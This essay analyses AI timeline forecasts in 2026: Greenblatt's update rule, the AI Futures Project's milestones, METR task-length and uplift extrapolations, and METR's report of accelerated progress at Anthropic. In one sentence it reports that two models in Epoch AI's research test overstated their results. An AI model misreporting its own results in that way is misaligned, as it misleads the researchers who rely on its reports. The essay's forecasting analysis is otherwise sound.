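Greenblatt wrote down in advance how he would update his forecast. If engineers were about three times as fast by June 2026 and AI usually completed tasks that take several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. He would then put the probability at 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031.

Going from 6% to 15% multiplies the odds by only 2.8. Even if everything was on schedule in June, he thought progress would probably stall before March. The speed-up probably happened but the long tasks did not, so his rule supports a figure between 6% and 15%. The unmet December marker should lower that figure further.

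Someone who began at 50% has to make a much bigger change. Suppose this person thinks that a marker such as AI completing two-week tasks would appear on time in 80% of the futures where powerful AI arrives by early 2027, and in 10% of the others. If the marker fails to appear, Bayes' rule gives:

| Powerful AI arrives | Before | After the missed marker |
|---|---|---|
| By early 2027 | 50% | 18% |
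| Later, but by the end of 2030 | 30% | 49% |
| After 2030 or never | 20% | 33% |

The chance for the original date falls by almost two thirds, but the chance of powerful AI by the end of 2030 falls only from 80% to 67%, so a missed marker mostly moves the expected date back. It would lower the 2030 figure more if the marker were also much more likely to appear in futures where powerful AI arrives in 2028 than in those where it never arrives.

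AI progress in 2026 was too slow for Anthropic's forecast but much faster than Greenblatt, a sceptic, had expected. He had predicted that engineers would be only 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year, and METR's trend reached his year-end figure of three hours at 80% reliability in May. By April he had almost doubled his estimate of the chance that AI could do all AI research and development by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%. His estimate had been about 25% at the beginning of 2025, but he lowered it later that year, after OpenAI released GPT-5, because progress until then had not included any very large jumps, as he explains in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

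### Other routes to the same date

The 18% in the table comes from futures where powerful AI arrives on time without passing the marker. That can happen because the markers, which Anthropic never agreed to, come from Greenblatt's version of the path. His version assumes fairly smooth progress and takes the order of the markers from *AI 2027*. That order has already proved wrong, since AI was completing huge, easily checked projects before it could reliably do an ordinary day's work.

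A new training method could let AI skip several steps. Greenblatt also describes an extreme hypothetical in which AI stays mediocre at judgment but does work it can check for itself so quickly and cheaply that it improves AI through enormous numbers of small experiments. Such an AI could speed up research massively while still failing at many ordinary engineering tasks.

AI progress can also meet a forecast's intermediate markers without reaching the predicted outcome. AI could make engineers 12 times as fast, meeting every speed marker up to September, but still be unable to replace any research team because it depends on engineers to choose the experiments.

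As of 5 December 2026, the forecast is unresolved. For it to come true by the end of April, AI would have to go in under five months from helping Anthropic's researchers to doing virtually all of their work. Anthropic finished training its newest known internal model in September or October and has not released it, so its employees will be the first people able to judge the forecast. Greenblatt expects strong public evidence soon after any company builds powerful AI, but if Anthropic builds it in April, outsiders might not be sure by July.

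## The AI Futures Project's chain of milestones

Greenblatt took the order of his markers from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast that describes step by step how AI might overtake people, with most of the change happening in 2027. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has kept revising its dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the project, and Eli Lifland works with him on the forecasts. Unlike Anthropic, the project attaches probabilities to its dates. It also explained each change it made in 2026, so readers can see how far a forecast can move and why.

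### The four milestones

The project forecasts four milestones, in this order:

- An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the project means by AGI.
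- Superintelligence is AI vastly better than people.

No company will face the choices in the first two definitions, so somebody will have to judge when AI has met them. The definitions are also less demanding than they sound, because a company might prefer losing its engineers to losing its AI even while the engineers were still doing useful work.

Reaching each milestone should speed up progress toward the next. Automated coders let researchers test more ideas, and superhuman AI researchers also decide which ideas to test, a skill the project calls research taste. In December 2025 the project released the AI Futures Model, which simulates the sequence many times with different assumptions. Within a run, assumptions that make the first milestone early tend to make the others early too, so the model avoids the multiple-stage fallacy of ignoring how steps are connected.

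### From task lengths to a date

To date the automated coder, the project first used METR's measurements of task length. As Witkin explains in *Against the METR graph*, METR fits a curve to AI's results on software tasks and finds the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. METR calls this the time horizon, and it also publishes a stricter version for 80% success. The time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that, as Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

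An extrapolation also needs a starting point and a target. The starting point here is METR's result from May 2026, about three hours at 80% success. Suppose an automated coder has to manage tasks of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, at the same success rate. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(2,000 / 3) ≈ 9.4

At four months each, they take a little over three years, until June 2029. Other doubling times and targets give very different dates:

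| Task length needed at 80% success | Doubling every 4 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | April 2028 | January 2029 | September 2029 |
| One working year | June 2029 | August 2030 | October 2031 |
| Three working years | January 2030 | May 2031 | October 2032 |

METR's data give some guidance on the columns but almost none on the rows. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say it is unclear what length an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite length would be enough.

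In April 2026, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of four months and a target of one year, but his median was mid-2028, a year earlier than the date in the table. This is partly because his model allows the doublings to get faster. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, 9.4 doublings take 25 months and the date becomes June 2028.

### Criticism of the original model

When the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the original *AI 2027* model in June 2025, a main objection was to its assumption that doublings get faster and faster. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months. AI then reaches any target within that time, almost regardless of its starting point. If AI had been limited to one-second tasks in May 2026, the same calculation would give an automated coder in May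 2029, only 11 months later than if it started with three-hour tasks. The assumption about acceleration therefore affects the forecast far more than METR's measurement of what AI can do.

In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland argues that people can't avoid decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Someone considering law school, for example, would pay a large cost now and recover it over a career, so they need at least a rough guess. This is a good reason to make a forecast, but it doesn't make a particular model more accurate.

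The project also corrected the model. In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections and partly because a METR study had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The original model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger version of the automated coder, but Lifland had already allowed for mistakes in the model by giving 2030 as his own median. By August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

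#### Test tasks and real work

Other critics object to the measurements themselves. Witkin points out that METR's tasks must be suitable for automatic scoring, involve no other people or AI agents, and rarely penalize mistakes, unlike much real work. The human completion times also come from a small sample that Witkin considers biased. Wiblin adds that the people who were timed had never seen the software before. An employee who knew it well might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time, which would make AI's results look less impressive.

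When AI has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, METR's rule of thumb is that it always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Trying again therefore helps only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the extrapolations with data from inside AI companies. AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (a figure Naam had adjusted upwards) and about nine minutes at Google. Task lengths estimated from AI's benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. In an April post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had estimated that METR's tests and ordinary work at an AI company differed by a factor of only two or three.

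A constant 33-fold gap would add about five doublings, or 20 months at the current pace, which would still leave an automated coder possible in the early 2030s. Naam's more damaging finding is that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal figure rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If the gap is growing, faster progress on METR's test does little to help predict when AI will be able to do a company's actual work.

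### Using engineers' speed instead

In August 2026 the project added a method based on uplift, the ratio of engineers' speed with AI to their speed without it. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the project assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate.

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His median was earlier, November 2027, partly because the full model includes AI speeding up its own development.

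The target is less uncertain than it is with task lengths, but the starting point is much harder to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's surveys showed a rise from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Kokotajlo took 1.04 from a METR experiment as a rough lower bound, though people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

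| Current uplift | Doubling time | Date of an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo's estimate) | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 (his lower bound) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The project's third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, but he chose the inputs to each, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have subconsciously picked values that fitted their existing views.

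### The most likely year and the median

The title *AI 2027* misled many readers, because 2027 was the year the forecasters thought AGI was most likely to arrive, not their median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 8% in 2029, with the other 50% spread thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029. The median in such forecasts is usually later than the most likely year, because AGI could take many decades to arrive but can't arrive before today.

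In early 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that the newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with newer medians or model results. The project accepts that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

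The next table gives only medians. Because the project has emphasised different milestones at different times, dates are comparable only within the same milestone.

| Forecast from | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
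| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved later during 2025 because progress seemed slower than in the scenario. Lifland also moved his after seeing early results from the AI Futures Model.

In April 2026 the project's forecasts moved to earlier dates, mainly because AI was improving quickly on METR's test. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortens his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowers the required task length from three years to one because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In the earlier table of task lengths, those two changes bring the date forward from May 2031 to June 2029. About seven of those 23 months come from the shorter required task length.

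The project also compares actual progress with its scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated that quantitative measures of progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, or 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. By August the estimated pace was 70% to 90% of the prediction.

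Uplift was well behind the other measures, partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how useful AI was at the start of the scenario. Uplift drives the rest of the chain, so benchmarks and data centres could stay on schedule for years without producing a superhuman AI researcher.

### METR's report as a test of the model

A forecast for 2028 also implies something about the present, so it can fail a test before 2028. The AI Futures Model failed one on 5 November 2026, when METR published its study of Anthropic.

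METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and studying test scores for models it had not released. Zvi quotes their main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the company's combined benchmark score had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused this.

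In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think these could explain why it lasted. METR guessed that Anthropic's use of AI caused about 80% of the extra speed. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 90% faster, and 80% of that is 72%, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

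In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call this surprising given their model. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had put the probability of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November at under 4%. The new figure was also five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although in August the world had been behind the scenario on most measures.

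The 1.7 figure is far from certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration in benchmark scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the data. Including every developer's models gives 1.4. If AI caused 80% of that smaller acceleration, its effect would be only about 1.3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like acceleration.

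Someone who fully trusted the model would have had good reason to doubt the measurement. Suppose METR's high result was five times as likely if AI's true effect was at least 1.7 as it was if the effect was smaller. Bayes' rule would then raise the probability of such a large effect from the model's 4% to only 17%. But a forecaster should also doubt the model. If there was an even chance that a rival model was right, and that model gave a 40% probability to an effect of at least 1.7, the starting probability would be 22%, and the measurement would raise it to 59%.

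### Keeping only the runs that match

In response, Lifland and his colleagues kept the model's assumptions but discarded every run in which AI's effect in November 2026 did not match METR's figure. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

They then also required AI to have made progress 1.2 times as fast in May, which moved the dates later. Many runs that reach 1.7 in November have a lower figure in May, such as 1.05, so they rise more steeply and continue to do so afterwards. The May requirement excludes these runs and leaves the slower-growing ones.

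The filter shows that the model can produce such a large effect and what the model implies if METR's estimate is right, but not whether the model is right. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, the filter keeps fewer than one run in 25, all from an extreme part of the forecast that nobody had much reason to check. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the remaining runs would still show AI's research ability causing it, and would show it continuing. The forecasters looked for reasons the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

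They also used simpler methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model runs that match METR's figure for November | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained from each point on the capabilities index keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks continues | late 2027 |
| Employees' reports of uplift keep rising exponentially | mid-2028 |

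These methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, Anthropic, so they aren't fully independent evidence for 2027. If Anthropic's benchmark scores overstated its progress, or its employees overestimated their own speed, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely accepted METR's findings but later changed his mind about what they meant. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but not in the computation used for experiments. If Anthropic's researchers had become more productive, it would have made sense to give them more computing power to test their ideas. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculates that twice the expected computation for experiments would make progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra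 help from AI.

If the two effects multiply, a factor of about 1.5 (1.9 divided by 1.24) is left for AI and everything else, so this explanation would reduce AI's share of the speed-up without removing it.

Tadepalli also doubts the reports from employees. He had earlier calculated that an AI making each researcher seven times as fast could produce most of the acceleration. But the same model implies that Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to giving up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own staff about a similar choice, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of an older one. Tadepalli estimates that the newer AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. However, OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI, not with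 no AI, and its researchers may use AI differently from Anthropic's.

#### Google DeepMind

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed the unusually good score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

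Google's leaders gave a different impression. The Random Archivist's *2027* quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in the same month that Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called RSI a major factor in the company's recent gains.

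These statements could both be true if AI is doing much of the work but the remaining problems are getting harder, which would keep progress steady. The situation could also have changed between October and late November. But Kavukcuoglu's remark included no measurement, so it is weaker evidence than the capability index. Tadepalli adds that Google DeepMind has been catching up with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is not what he would expect if a lead in automated research determined who builds the best models.

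#### Tests of AI doing research

Direct tests give mixed results because they cover different parts of research. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave AI eight open-ended problems and measured how well it chose experiments, while a separate coding agent ran them. To reach the same result, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computation of the best human expert attempt on each problem. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

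AI did much worse when it had to invent something. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments costing thousands of dollars. Both models also overstated their results. In an earlier study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both results.

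The first test suggests AI may already have better research taste than most experts on problems with a clear score. The others suggest it can't yet reliably find and judge a new idea. A superhuman AI researcher needs both abilities. METR's finding of faster progress concerns only well-specified tasks.

Even less evidence supports the next step in the chain, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every other field. Tadepalli notes that METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research, not whether the step would follow quickly. It might depend on data from those other fields, which could take much longer to collect.

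### The range of forecasts in late 2026

Lifland and his colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier, but many are less confident about 2027.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Unless someone slows AI down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks that people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

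Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He now expects it sooner, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he explains that AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and argued for it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November.

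| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
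| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. Erdil could be right about full automation in 2040 even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. But the 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 conflicts with a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts a year earlier, unless such AI could arrive without an explosion.

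Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's board, gave a more urgent warning in a personal capacity. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster could kill very large numbers of people or someone could overthrow the government. He gave no probability, and "a reasonable chance" could mean 5% to one listener and 40% to another. Mother Jones adds that even most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely a few years away.

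Agreement among the people with short forecasts is also weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently, because many of them know each other and were reacting to the same report. For example, Cotra wrote that a simple extrapolation of METR's findings implied superintelligence within a year, and she thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help or comments on her article.

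### Assuming nobody slows down

The November forecast for a superhuman AI researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Before August 2026, the project's supplementary material implied that its dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some of its forecasters assumed there would be none. They then agreed to forecast what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically possible.

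A conditional forecast is useful to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, but it isn't the probability that the event will happen. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. If the chance of a slowdown is 30%, then

P(arrival in 2027) = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

A forecaster could therefore think such an AI "will likely arrive" in 2027 if the condition is met, but still expect it not to arrive that year.

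Anthropic is deliberately delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research in the meantime, and the delay doesn't bind other companies.

The estimate also makes the forecast easier to score. The project has not said how long a slowdown must be to count as "substantial", so its forecasters could blame a delay if 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher. They can't reasonably blame this delay, because they estimated its effect at two to three days. A better specification would set a minimum, such as a government order or an agreement among the leading companies that stops large training runs for at least three months.

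The forecasters hope the condition will fail, and in the same update they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies agreed to a long pause early in 2027, the forecast itself could not be tested, though people could still check what its model implied about AI research up to that point.
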